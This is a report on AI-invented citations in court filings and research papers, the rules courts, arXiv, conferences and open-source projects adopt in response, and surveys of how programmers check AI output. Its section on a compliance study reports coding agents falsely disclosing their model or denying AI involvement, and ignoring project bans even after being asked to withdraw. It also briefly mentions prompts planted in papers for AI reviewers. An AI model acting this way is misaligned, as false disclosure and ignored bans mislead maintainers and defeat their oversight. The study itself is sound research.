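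Nobody knows how many filings involve AI. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 documented US cases with roughly 40 million filed since January 2023. That is about one in 42,000, but the ratio is a poor measure of the risk of using AI, because most of the 40 million probably involved no AI and the 955 include only cases in which someone caught a fake. Both the courts and Charlotin have missed some fakes. In one Kansas case, the court warned a litigant without establishing whether his brief contained any, and Charlotin's citation checker found at least two.

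The quarterly count of new cases began to fall in 2026. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by late November. He logged 462 for the first quarter of the year, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth, which would reach about 200 at that pace.

Some of the fall will disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The database had 2,184 entries on 10 October, so he added about 150 in the following six weeks. As only 117 entries date from the fourth quarter, at least 33 of the additions must have been older decisions. The third-quarter figure will probably keep rising, though it would take many late additions to match the first quarter's.

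Robert reports that Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools rather than to the harsher penalties that preceded it. The timing also fits deterrence poorly, because courts are slow. In *Doiban*, the other side flagged the fake citations in April 2025, but the penalty came in March 2026. Many of the decisions from early 2026 must therefore concern briefs that lawyers filed before the largest penalties existed.

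People who represent themselves are a rough comparison group for lawyers because they use the same AI models but have no licence to lose, and judges tend to go easier on them. In the January sample, 16 of the 28 self-represented litigants received a warning, compared with five of the 22 lawyers. If fear of professional discipline were the main reason for the fall, lawyers should make up a shrinking share of the cases. Pfefferkorn's study, eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) and Vaquill AI's tracker give US totals from the database at three different dates.

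| Date of count | Cases involving lawyers | Cases involving self-represented litigants | Lawyers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 114 | 160 | 42% |
| March 2026 | 257 | 412 | 38% |
| October 2026 | about 587 | about 885 | 40% |

Lawyers' share of new cases rose slightly, from 36% of those added between the first two dates to 41% of those added between the second and the third. The penalties lawyers faced were growing over the same period. This favours Charlotin's explanation, since better models would help both lawyers and other litigants. It isn't conclusive, because lawyers may have taken up AI faster than other litigants in 2026, which would hide some deterrence.

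The fall in decisions may also overstate the fall in errors. Elrod observed that the errors are now often false quotations or misstatements attributed to real cases. The briefs in *Farris* cited only real cases, but they contained three invented quotations and misstated two holdings. The Ninth Circuit judges thought such errors might prove more dangerous in the long run than invented cases, because they are harder to notice. If models have stopped inventing cases but still misdescribe them, the number of decisions will fall further than the number of errors. Lawyers could even be checking less than before while the number of decisions falls.

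Charlotin told Robert that there were not "that many cases, all things considered". That is a reasonable view of the cases courts have caught, but they may have missed many others.

### Proposals to make the rule deter more

Rodriguez would amend Rule 11 in three ways. Every federal court would judge lawyers by whether they acted reasonably, so a lawyer in New York could no longer avoid punishment by showing that she had not meant to mislead anyone. Judges could order offenders to pay the other side's fees without the procedural steps the rule now requires. The 21-day safe harbour would no longer cover AI-invented material.

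The first change would raise the chance of a penalty in courts that now look for something worse than carelessness. The second would probably do more. Fees can be much larger than fines, as *Couvrette* shows, and opponents who might recover them have a reason to look up citations. Opponents already read the brief, so this could increase detection without much extra work for judges.

The third change, removing the safe harbour, is harder to defend. Rodriguez argues that it would bring fakes to the court's attention sooner, because an opponent would not have to wait three weeks to ask for sanctions. But a lawyer who receives a warning today can withdraw the brief and pay nothing, which gives her a strong reason to act quickly. Without the safe harbour, she would have to trust the judge to reward her honesty, and *Johnson v. Dunn* suggests that the judge may not. A compromise would keep the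 safe harbour for lawyers who tell the court what went wrong, but make them cover the opponent's costs.

Courts could also use software to look for fake citations themselves, an approach Liu, Stammbach and Henderson consider in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* If a court scanned every brief on arrival, a lawyer who cited an invented case would almost certainly be caught. Even a $1,000 fine would then outweigh the $600 cost of checking a brief before filing, if invented cases were common enough in unchecked briefs. The court would also learn what share of all filings contain invented cases, which can't be learned by counting published decisions. A lawyer could still get away with citing a real case for something it never decided.

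## How scholarly publishing deals with invented references

People have less to gain from finding an invented reference in a research paper than in a court filing, where it may win the case for the opposing lawyer. Most of the people who might notice one in a paper are volunteers who are looking for other things. Still, researchers have measured invented references in papers on a larger scale than anyone has in court filings. Since 2025, arXiv and some large conferences have also begun to punish authors for them.

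### Who might notice

Co-authors see a paper first and can delete a bad reference. If they post the paper on arXiv, a website for preprints (papers that have usually not been through peer review), a moderator decides whether it belongs there. arXiv's nearly 300 volunteer moderators handle about 1,000 papers a day, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), which retold a report in Nature. They can refuse a paper, but they do not systematically check its references. Peer reviewers can recommend rejection to a journal's editor or a conference's organisers. After publication, a reader can complain, and a journal can correct or retract the paper.

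Someone who knows the supposed author may be the quickest to spot an invented reference. Rudge spotted one this way in Deloitte's report. This works less well when the author is invented too. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found that names in invented references were 22.2% less likely than usual to match a real researcher's publication record. They also found that the rate of invented references falls sharply as teams get larger. Co-authors may be catching some of them, but solo authors may also differ in experience or in how they use AI.

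### How many references are invented

Auditors have to separate invented references from typing errors and from real works that databases miss. Zhao and colleagues searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references. They used an AI model to remove non-academic sources and repair badly extracted titles, then tried Google Scholar. Some real references still matched nothing, so the researchers treated the failure rate from before ChatGPT as ordinary error and counted only the excess as invented. This works if the rate of ordinary error stayed constant. If authors have since begun citing more obscure or very recent work, some of the excess is real references that the searches missed.

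In an audit published in The Lancet, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues judged the references in biomedical papers individually. They classed a reference as fabricated if they could not find it in any database. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), they used AI to tell fabrications from formatting differences such as shortened titles.

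Smaller audits rely more on people. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, scanned papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and had staff confirm what the software flagged. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses the results. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined research on computing education, and *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) surveys of AI research. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covered three conferences on language technology.

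| Audit | Sample | Invented references found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million papers, 2020 to 2025 | By August 2025, 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology), 1.91% on SSRN (social science and law), 0.27% in PubMed Central (biomedical journals) |
| Topaz and colleagues | 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, January 2023 to February 2026 | In one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, one in 277 in early 2026 |
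| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025 | 100, in 53 papers (1.1%) |
| Sakai and colleagues | All ACL, NAACL and EMNLP papers, 2024 and 2025 | In nearly 300 papers, half of them from EMNLP 2025 |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | Computing-education papers, with 464 suspect references checked by hand | 30, in 14 papers |
| *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* | 50 surveys of AI research | 13, in 4 papers |

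The two largest audits both found that invented references are becoming more common, but their estimates differ 27-fold for much the same literature. Zhao and colleagues found that 0.27% of references were invented in a sample of PubMed Central papers. Those papers have about 51 references each, so that is about 14 invented references per 100 papers. Topaz's group found about 0.5 per 100 papers in late 2025, according to figures reported by Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University.

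Much of the gap may come from the references that Topaz's group left out. The group checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that the database assigns to each paper it lists, and so excluded 23% of the references, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*. An invented paper has no such identifier, so the audit could catch a fake only if somebody had attached one to it, perhaps one belonging to another paper. The Lancet figure is probably far too low, and the figure from Zhao and colleagues may be somewhat too high.

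The audits also differ in what they count as an invented reference. One reference in *Testing Our Foundations* has a real title and the right conference, but every author's name is wrong. The researchers counted it as fabricated, whereas Zhao and colleagues would have accepted it because the title exists. Such a reference could come from an author who had read the right paper and asked a chatbot to format the entry.

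Banning authors makes more sense if a few of them are responsible for most invented references. On arXiv, Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. They conclude that the problem is spread across many seemingly legitimate papers. In the 50 surveys, however, two papers contained 11 of the 13 fabrications. That sample is too small to overturn the arXiv finding, but the disagreement is worth settling.

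### How far the inventions get

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. The moderators may not have noticed the other 21.2% either. Rejected papers contained invented references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones, but moderators may have rejected them for other faults.

Journals do not appear to do much better. The researchers found the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. The comparison may slightly understate how many invented references journals catch, because it leaves out any preprints that reviewers rejected. At NeurIPS, however, three to five reviewers had read each of the 53 affected papers, and the organisers had told reviewers that year to flag invented references.

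Looking up a title may also become less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that seem to exist only in other papers' reference lists. A careful author who searches for one of these titles will find an entry and may be reassured. None of the large audits measures how often authors cite a real paper for something it doesn't say, which Zhao and colleagues consider the more common problem.

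### What authors now risk

arXiv announced its toughest penalty in May 2026. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, wrote that if a paper contains incontrovertible evidence that its authors did not check an AI's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper", as 404 Media reported. His examples were invented references and leftover remarks from the chatbot, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. Authors face a one-year ban, after which a peer-reviewed venue must accept their work before they can post it. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a slightly milder version to CERN Courier (2026), in which the peer-review condition applies in some cases and typically ends after three papers. He presented the ban as a way to enforce existing standards. arXiv generally holds all co-authors responsible, which gives each of them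 a reason to look at the references.

The standard of proof protects innocent authors, but it also lets an author avoid the ban by deleting the chatbot's remarks and confirming that each title exists, without reading any of the cited papers. Enforcement will also take a lot of work. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, said that arXiv would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If it pursued only a few, he said, authors would have little reason to change.

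The numbers support his worry. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 3,353 invented references appeared on arXiv in August 2025 alone. If each affected paper had three, which is only a guess, arXiv would have more than 1,100 cases to judge from that month. 澎湃新闻 reports that arXiv banned a group of authors in May but does not give the size of the group.

Conferences can desk-reject a paper, which means refusing it without sending it for review. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, requires authors to disclose any use of an LLM and holds them responsible for the result. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, does not require authors to disclose routine uses such as grammar editing in 2026, but its guidelines make them responsible for verifying citations.

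ACL, the main conference on language technology, has gone further. Its organisers desk rejected submissions in which reviewers had found nonexistent references. During final checks of papers already accepted for 2026, they found more than 100 others. Software flagged the references, and senior organisers confirmed that the works did not exist. In its statement on the desk rejections, ACL called such references a clear violation whether a human or an LLM had written them.

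The organisers of NeurIPS had been more forgiving. After GPTZero published its findings, they said the content of the affected papers was "not necessarily invalidated", in a statement quoted by the blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026). Their example was an author who gives an LLM a partial description of a source and asks it for a formatted reference. That could explain a citation that lists the wrong authors for a real paper, but it is a poor excuse for citing a paper that doesn't exist.

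Publishers have mostly punished the worst cases after publication. Tay describes a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted because it could not verify 25 of the 46 references, and an article retracted after 12 of its 14 references reportedly did not exist. A paper with one fake among 50 references is less likely to be retracted. According to Practical Neurology, the Lancet audit recommends that journals check references automatically when authors submit a manuscript and screen what they have already published.

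### arXiv limits submissions

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a calendar month and three active submissions at once. Writing on arXiv's behalf in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explained that people used to be limited in how fast they could write papers, so moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded that pace. In September arXiv received 40,363 submissions, about twice as many as two years earlier, which led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris called the limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

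arXiv also gave fairness as a reason. Dietterich said that a fairly small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time with poor papers, delaying other people's work by days or weeks, as Gault (2026) reported. arXiv complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who split one study into several articles.

The limit restricts how much of moderators' time each submitter can use, but it doesn't test whether anyone has checked a paper. It allows an author to post two papers full of invented references in a month. Someone who has verified every reference in three papers must still hold one back until the next month. The limit may encourage some care because rejected submissions count towards it, as Avasthi (2026) points out. She criticises the policy because the pace of science now depends on how much time volunteers have. Large collaborations can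 also avoid the limit easily by taking turns, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) predicted, because it applies to the person who submits the paper. Five co-authors could post ten papers a month this way.

Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), but October has one more day than September, and the daily average rose by only about 1%. The author cap may have slowed growth, since monthly submissions had risen from about 30,000 between March and July to 40,000 in September, but one month is too little to tell. Even a large fall would show only that moderators had fewer papers to read.

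### When reviewers use AI

Peer review is supposed to be an independent check on the author. If a reviewer pastes the paper into a chatbot and submits the answer, perhaps no human has examined the references, the argument or the review. The editor also doesn't get the judgment of the expert he asked, although an AI reviewer connected to a database might look up more references than a tired human would.

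NeurIPS requires reviewers of its 2026 position papers, which argue for a point of view, to promise not to write reviews with AI, because the submissions are confidential. It may desk reject the work of reviewers who break the promise. Under the guidelines for another NeurIPS track, reviewers who seriously misuse LLMs also put their own submissions at risk. This penalty is clever because conference reviewers are often authors too. However, those guidelines direct the search for misuse to reviews already identified as low quality, so a polished AI-written review may go unnoticed.

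Some authors seem to expect AI reviewers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that prompts addressed to such reviewers have appeared in published papers. Editors can be careless too. Retraction Watch also describes an editorial co-written by the editors of a higher education journal, in which at least nine of the 31 references did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors.

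### Why researchers face less pressure than lawyers

When a lawyer cites an invented case, it harms particular people, because the opponent has to answer it, often at a client's expense, and the lawyer's own client may lose. In research, an invented reference usually does a little harm to many readers, who waste time looking for the paper, and to honest authors, who wait longer for a moderator. The harm can be serious in medicine. Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Citation integrity in the AI era* that false or unsupported citations may distort clinical recommendations. Even then, the patient affected is unlikely to see the reference.

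Detection is also slower and less certain than in court, because nobody has to reply to a paper as Avianca's lawyers had to reply to the brief in *Mata*. Researchers don't recover legal fees for reporting a fake reference. A fake reference in a 2023 medical paper could go unnoticed until Topaz's group scanned the paper three years later.

A year's ban or a rejected conference paper could still hurt a young researcher looking for a job, and Zhao and colleagues found that authors who cite invented papers tend to have published less than their peers. But the penalty depends on where the author sent the paper. An author banned from arXiv can post elsewhere, whereas a judge can punish any lawyer who appears before her.

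These differences probably help explain why the norm seems less firm in research. Both professions hold authors responsible for their references. But judges treat an invented case as a serious failing even when they impose no penalty, while Dietterich and the NeurIPS organisers disagreed about whether an invented reference discredits the rest of a paper. Incentives can't be the whole explanation, since ACL and NeurIPS have similar authors and reviewers but responded differently.

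The purpose of the citation may matter as much. A precedent is part of the reason a court should rule for the client. In a machine-learning paper, a reference often only credits earlier work, and the experiments can be valid without it. If the purpose of the citation matters most, researchers would be strictest about review articles and medical guidelines, where the cited studies are the evidence. The audits don't test this because they count errors and don't measure what researchers expect of one another.

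It is also too early to say whether weaker penalties lead to more invented references. Comparing the two professions would require knowing what share of briefs contain a fake reference and how many researchers have been punished for one.

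## How rules spread from one community to another

Judges, conference organisers and maintainers enforce their rules differently, but many of the rules require whoever submits work to have checked it. Communities with the same problem may have arrived at this rule separately or adopted it from one another. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, describes three ways organisations in the same field become alike: they yield to pressure from bodies they depend on, they imitate others when they are unsure what to do, and they hire people whose professional training taught them the same practices. DiMaggio and Powell stressed that organisations can grow more alike without becoming more effective, so the popularity of a rule is weak evidence that it works.

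### Pressure from above

The American Bar Association (ABA) published its first ethics guidance on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. The opinion covers six areas of a lawyer's duties, according to 2Civility's *Breaking Down the ABA's Guidance on Using Generative AI in Legal Practice*. Rovini (2026), in *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*, says it requires lawyers to understand what AI tools can and can't do, and to independently verify the output before relying on it.

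The ABA can't discipline anyone, but its opinions matter because state courts and bar regulators, which can, often base their own rules on ABA models. On AI, though, regulators in California, Florida, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania had issued guidance before the ABA released Opinion 512, which draws on many of the same ethical rules, as Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* points out. Judge Starr's certificate was also more than a year old by then. The ABA mostly collected what others had said and gave later writers a single document to cite.

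Judges can put more direct pressure on lawyers through standing orders, but the orders vary. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) contrasted Judge Vaden, who wants lawyers to identify the AI tool and the passages it helped to write, with Judge Johnston, who only reminds them of their existing duties. Ropes & Gray's online tracker, *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, has 145 entries for rules or decisions that require disclosure, verification or both, and only five for those that prohibit AI. Some entries are decisions in individual cases, so 145 is not the number of judges with such a rule.

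Lawyers must obey a judge's standing order, but judges usually write these orders without being pressed to, and the rule spread as they imitated one another. Several judges followed Starr's version, according to the law firm Gentry Locke. A bankruptcy court in Oklahoma adopted the substance of Starr's order and added Vaden's requirement that lawyers certify they have not disclosed confidential information. Judge Padin in New Jersey added a requirement that lawyers identify which portion of the filing AI had drafted. One magistrate judge in Illinois instead copied a broader order covering every kind of AI, and requires a certificate even from lawyers who use it only for research.

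The Fifth Circuit proposed a similar rule but decided against it in June 2024. Lawyers would have had to certify either that they had not used generative AI in drafting or that a human had reviewed the AI's text, including citations and legal analysis, for accuracy and approved it. The rule would have been the first of its kind in a federal appeals court, according to *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Decides Not To Adopt Its Proposed Rule* (Losey, 2024). The judges reminded lawyers that they already had to check their filings, and added that "'I used AI' will not be an excuse for an otherwise sanctionable offense."

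That reminder, the Fifth Circuit's *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, appears to contain a faulty citation. It bases the duty to check on Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 6(b)(1)(B), but the judges probably meant Rule 46(b)(1)(B), which concerns lawyers' misconduct and which Elrod names in her later account. King & Spalding's *U.S. Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024) repeated the citation and correctly explained that Rule 6(b)(1)(B) deals with forms for notices of appeal, but did not mention that this rule doesn't support a duty to check accuracy.

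Two law scholars told Law360 that they hoped other courts would follow the Fifth Circuit's example, according to *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*. In *Whiting*, the Sixth Circuit relied on existing rules and its inherent authority instead of a special AI rule, as Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* notes. The judges also held that a court may order lawyers to disclose their use of AI without violating the confidentiality of their work for a client.

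Other courts have since taken the opposite approach. A lawyer's signature in Florida now represents that she has verified her legal authorities, including any that AI produced, under a rule that Rabb (2026) reported in June in *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*. State Bar of Wisconsin's *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule* explained the rule to Wisconsin lawyers. Connecticut's judges require independent verification of AI-generated citations, authorities and evidence, and threaten sanctions that could end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. In November the Tenth Circuit required human review of all filings that use AI, which Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, calls unprecedented for a federal appeals court. A committee advising Pennsylvania's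 supreme court is working on a verification rule, according to Couloumbis (2026), in *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers*.

The Tenth Circuit adopted much the same requirement that the Fifth Circuit had dropped as unnecessary two years earlier. The Tenth Circuit's judges either thought an explicit rule would get more attention or had seen enough fakes to want to try something else.

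### Imitation under uncertainty

Nobody can order an independent open-source project to adopt an AI policy, so maintainers who want one often start from another project's. LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy* includes some text credited to a proposal by Fedora, a version of Linux, under a licence that allows copying with credit. It also lists QEMU's ban among its influences, although LLVM permits AI. GregTech, which adds machinery to the game Minecraft, based its *AI Policy* on Ghostty's and credits it. A developer who posts as hongminhee also praised Ghostty's policy and was considering something similar, although his projects were not yet at Ghostty's scale. Borrowing a respected project's rules, perhaps before facing the same problems, is close to what DiMaggio and Powell meant by imitation.

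Some copying seems to go unacknowledged. In the policies that Hora and colleagues quote, two Python libraries, attrs and Requests, use the same sentence, "Absolutely no unsupervised agentic tools like OpenClaw" (OpenClaw is an autonomous agent). Plate and the OpenClaw project both declare that "AI PRs are first-class citizens here" (PRs are pull requests). The quotations don't show who wrote either sentence first, and both projects in a pair may have taken it from a third. Anyone looking for a model policy can also consult the public list of 106 policies that volunteers maintain and that Robles and German used.

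A community that copies another's rules may soon rewrite them. According to It's FOSS's *Open Source Project LLVM Says Yes to AI-Generated Code*, the LLVM maintainer Reid Kleckner borrowed heavily from Fedora for his first draft, which also limited newcomers to 150 lines of code, not counting tests. After months of feedback, he replaced vague phrases about "owning the contribution" with a requirement that contributors review their work and be ready to answer questions about it. Fedora's text may have been more useful to LLVM as a starting point for debate than as a finished rule.

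Projects also seem to be settling on a file name. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 dedicated policy files, of which eight were created in 2025 and 84 in 2026. They treat AI_POLICY.md as the standard name, and one project moved its existing policy into a file with that name. The researchers compare this with contributor guides and codes of conduct, which also began as improvised documents and later acquired recognisable names and locations.

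The evidence for a standard is weaker than it looks, however, because the researchers found these files by searching for AI_POLICY.md and similar names, and would have missed policies with unusual names. Most maintainers who set AI rules added them to a general contributor guide, which contributors were already supposed to read. In the main sample of 2,000 projects, the researchers found 228 that did this, compared with 34 that put the rules in an instruction file for agents and only 33 that had a dedicated file.

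Judges imitate one another by quoting earlier decisions, including ones that don't bind them. In *Whiting*, the Sixth Circuit quoted the demand in *Noland* that lawyers personally read what they cite, though *Noland* came from a California state court whose decisions the Sixth Circuit doesn't have to follow. In *Fletcher*, Judge Elrod of the Fifth Circuit quoted the statement that a lawyer must "ensure that the legal propositions and authority generated are trustworthy" from *ByoPlanet*, a 2025 decision by a federal trial court in Florida. A month later, in *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026), a trial court within the Fifth Circuit quoted the same statement from her opinion. Elrod was free to ignore *ByoPlanet*, but trial courts in her circuit have to follow the Fifth Circuit's rulings. The statement now appears in three decisions, which makes it look better established, though only one court worked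 out the wording.

### Professional training

In DiMaggio and Powell's third route, people spread the rules. Lawyers change firms, attend the same courses and read the same journals, so they can carry a rule into offices that no judge has ever dealt with. Opinion 512 has spread largely this way. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Muchman, 2024) explained it in a journal about admission to the bar. Rovini, writing for New York litigators, turned the duty to verify into a routine in which lawyers obtain every cited case from a primary source and check the quotations against it, and a supervisor signs off and documents having done so.

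Much of this teaching is optional. Losey describes a course called *"My AI Did It!" Is No Excuse for Unethical or Unprofessional Conduct*, which the Florida Bar approved for continuing-education credit. A lawyer who chooses that course probably already suspects that AI makes things up, so the people who most need it may be the least likely to attend. Judges' training has a similar gap. In June 2026 the National Center for State Courts knew of no state court system that specifically required AI training for judicial officers, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). Elrod listed courses among the things that had failed to stop the fake citations.

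Some judges have tried to use penalties to teach other lawyers. In January 2026, Judge Mark Kearney in Philadelphia punished two lawyers over at least eight invented citations. One had to pay $4,000 to a nonprofit legal service provider, and the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group as a "lesson" for others in intellectual property law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). Other firms could then copy the policy, so this order combines all three routes. The Sixth Circuit also used its opinion in *Farris* to teach, listing six steps for lawyers who use AI, according to AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*.

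Public databases help by showing that separate incidents are part of a pattern. Elrod could cite Charlotin's running total as evidence of a growing problem in the courts, whereas a judge who knew of only one invented case might blame a careless lawyer. Elrod's decision then became an entry in the AI Incident Database, a separate public collection of reports of harm involving AI, where people outside the law may find it.

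### Why disclosure rules still conflict

Communities have agreed more easily that somebody must check AI output than on what authors must disclose. For example, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026), New York's courts issued a guide in October 2026 that tells lawyers to verify every citation and keep a record of doing so, but doesn't require them to disclose that they used AI. Vaden's order does require disclosure. A lawyer who works in several courts can usually comply with all their rules by disclosing more than each one requires.

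Open-source contributors can't always do that. FreeCAD, a design program, asks for disclosure in both the pull request and a labelled line in the commit message. The Requests project tells contributors to remove any line that names an LLM as co-author. Some coding agents add such a line by default, so a contributor who never changes the setting could follow Apache Kafka's rules and break those of Requests and RustPython. Each project sets its own rules, so no single change is subject to conflicting ones, but contributors can break one project's rules by following habits they learned in another.

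Even projects that ask for similar information may classify it differently. Hora and colleagues describe two projects that sort contributions into three levels of AI involvement. PicoClaw uses fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated and mostly human-written, while Kornia uses AI-generated, AI-assisted and human-written. If a contributor has an AI draft a function and then rewrites much of it, PicoClaw would call the result mostly AI-generated, but Kornia could call it AI-assisted. If the AI only completed a few lines, PicoClaw would call the change mostly human-written, while Kornia reserves "human-written" for work done without AI. A researcher who combined the labels from both projects would be mixing categories that are defined differently.

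Projects may disagree partly because they want disclosure for different purposes. LLVM uses labels to help reviewers and does not try to track which parts of its code AI generated. Requests removes the labels but insists that contributors take "full ownership of every line". Some kernel developers wanted model names so that they could trace faulty code later. No single format would suit all of these purposes. Verification rules may have spread more easily because authors were already responsible for their work, so communities had little new to agree on.

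### Whether coding agents follow the rules

All three routes assume that the person bound by a rule can learn of it and has some reason to care. Coding agents now do much of the work that these rules govern. In July 2026, Yang and colleagues tested whether agents follow the rules. They collected 455 AI rules from 102 open-source communities and tested four kinds, which required an agent to refuse to contribute where the project bans AI, disclose its involvement, run certain checks, or leave a particular step to a human.

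The researchers chose 106 real, fairly simple issues from 49 projects and checked that the relevant rule was already in force at the time. Each agent received the issue and a copy of the project from before the fix, with all later history removed so it couldn't look up the answer. It had to produce a change and a pull request description. Software checked plain facts, such as which tests had run. An AI judge decided the rest and had to cite evidence from the record of the run.

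The agents first worked without help. In separate runs, the researchers used a file that agents load automatically to give them either a one-sentence reminder that the project had an AI policy or the rule itself. Finally, if an agent had broken a rule in its unaided run, the researchers sent it one message to identify the rule and ask it to correct the work. The table gives the lowest and highest compliance among the four agents, which used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last column also counts runs that complied without a correction.

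| What the rule requires | No help | Rule quoted in a file the agent loads | After one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to contribute | 0% | 0% to 10% | 0% to 23% |
| Disclose AI use truthfully | 17% to 40% | 20% to 77% | 55% to 97% |
| Run a required check | 4% to 92% | 8% to 92% | 90% to 100% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | No estimate | 0% to 33% |

The 92% figure is for GPT-5.5, but it is little evidence that the agent was obeying the projects' rules. Agents seldom opened the policy files, and quoting the rule barely changed how often any of them ran the checks. GPT-5.5 seems to test its work whatever a project's rules are. The standard was also low, since an agent passed if it ran any of the required checks, even one that failed.

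Some disclosures were false. Agents using GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude, and some agents ticked a box stating that no AI had been involved. A maintainer who checked only for a disclosure would have accepted the wrong names. Yang and colleagues suggest that the software running the model should fill in the name automatically, since it can identify the model.

Bans were the least effective rules. Even after a message that quoted the ban and asked it to withdraw, GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew in only seven of 30. The researchers argue that more capable models resist more, but in their closest comparison GPT-5.5 withdrew in none of 30 runs and GPT-5.3-Codex in two of 30, a difference that could easily be chance. The results for rules that leave a step to a human are even less certain, because each agent had only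 nine or ten runs.

The test is also a little harsh on the agents, because it treats preparing a pull request as submitting one. In practice, the person who asked for the fix might read the project's policy and decide not to send it. But someone who relied on the agent to mention a ban would seldom have heard about it. Yang and colleagues suspect that developers have so far rewarded agents only for finishing the task. Newer models may do better, particularly if developers begin to reward them for stopping.

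Given these results, the choice of file matters more for agents than for human readers. People can easily find a policy in AI_POLICY.md, but many agents will never open it. Yang and colleagues recommend putting rules about disclosure and testing in the file that agents load at the start, and replying automatically when an agent breaks one. For bans and required human steps, they recommend controls that don't depend on the agent's cooperation, such as a bot that closes AI-written pull requests or a check that blocks a merge until a person has approved it.

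## Why people check less than they say they should

Most of the rules on AI output that courts, conferences and open-source projects have written depend on people checking carefully when nobody is watching. A project can block a merge until someone approves it, for example, but it can't make that person read the code. Programmers and lawyers say in surveys that AI output needs checking, and many programmers admit that they don't always do it. It is harder to find out how much checking they skip, and whether they skip more as they get used to the tools.

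### What programmers say

The most quoted figures come from Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). In October 2025 the company surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage those who do, all of whom had used AI at work in the past year. It reported that 96% do not fully trust AI-generated code to be correct, yet only 48% always check it before committing it. Sonar sells software that checks code, so it gains if readers conclude that AI code needs more checking. It also says users of its product are 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI-generated code.

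Both headline figures come from a five-point agreement scale, and Sonar counted only complete agreement as agreement. The 96% is everyone except the 4% who completely agreed that they trust AI code to be functionally correct, so it includes people who somewhat agreed. The 48% leaves out another 27% who somewhat agreed that they always check AI code, which presumably means that they usually do. Sonar could just as accurately have reported that 75% of programmers agree that they always check and 14% disagree. The gap would still exist, but it would look much smaller.

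The question also doesn't define checking. A programmer who runs the tests and one who reads every line could both say they always check. Someone who commits code without looking at it may still check it before asking a colleague to review it. On the other hand, people tend to overstate their good habits in surveys, and Sonar had no record of what its respondents did.

Other answers in the same survey suggest that confidence in the code isn't why people skip the check. Of the respondents, 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, and 59% said that reviewing, testing and correcting AI output takes moderate or substantial effort. AI code was harder to review than a colleague's code for 38% and easier for 27%.

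Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) is much larger, with 30,903 respondents, of whom 14,304 answered a question about how much they trust AI output at work.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
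| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI | 0.5% |

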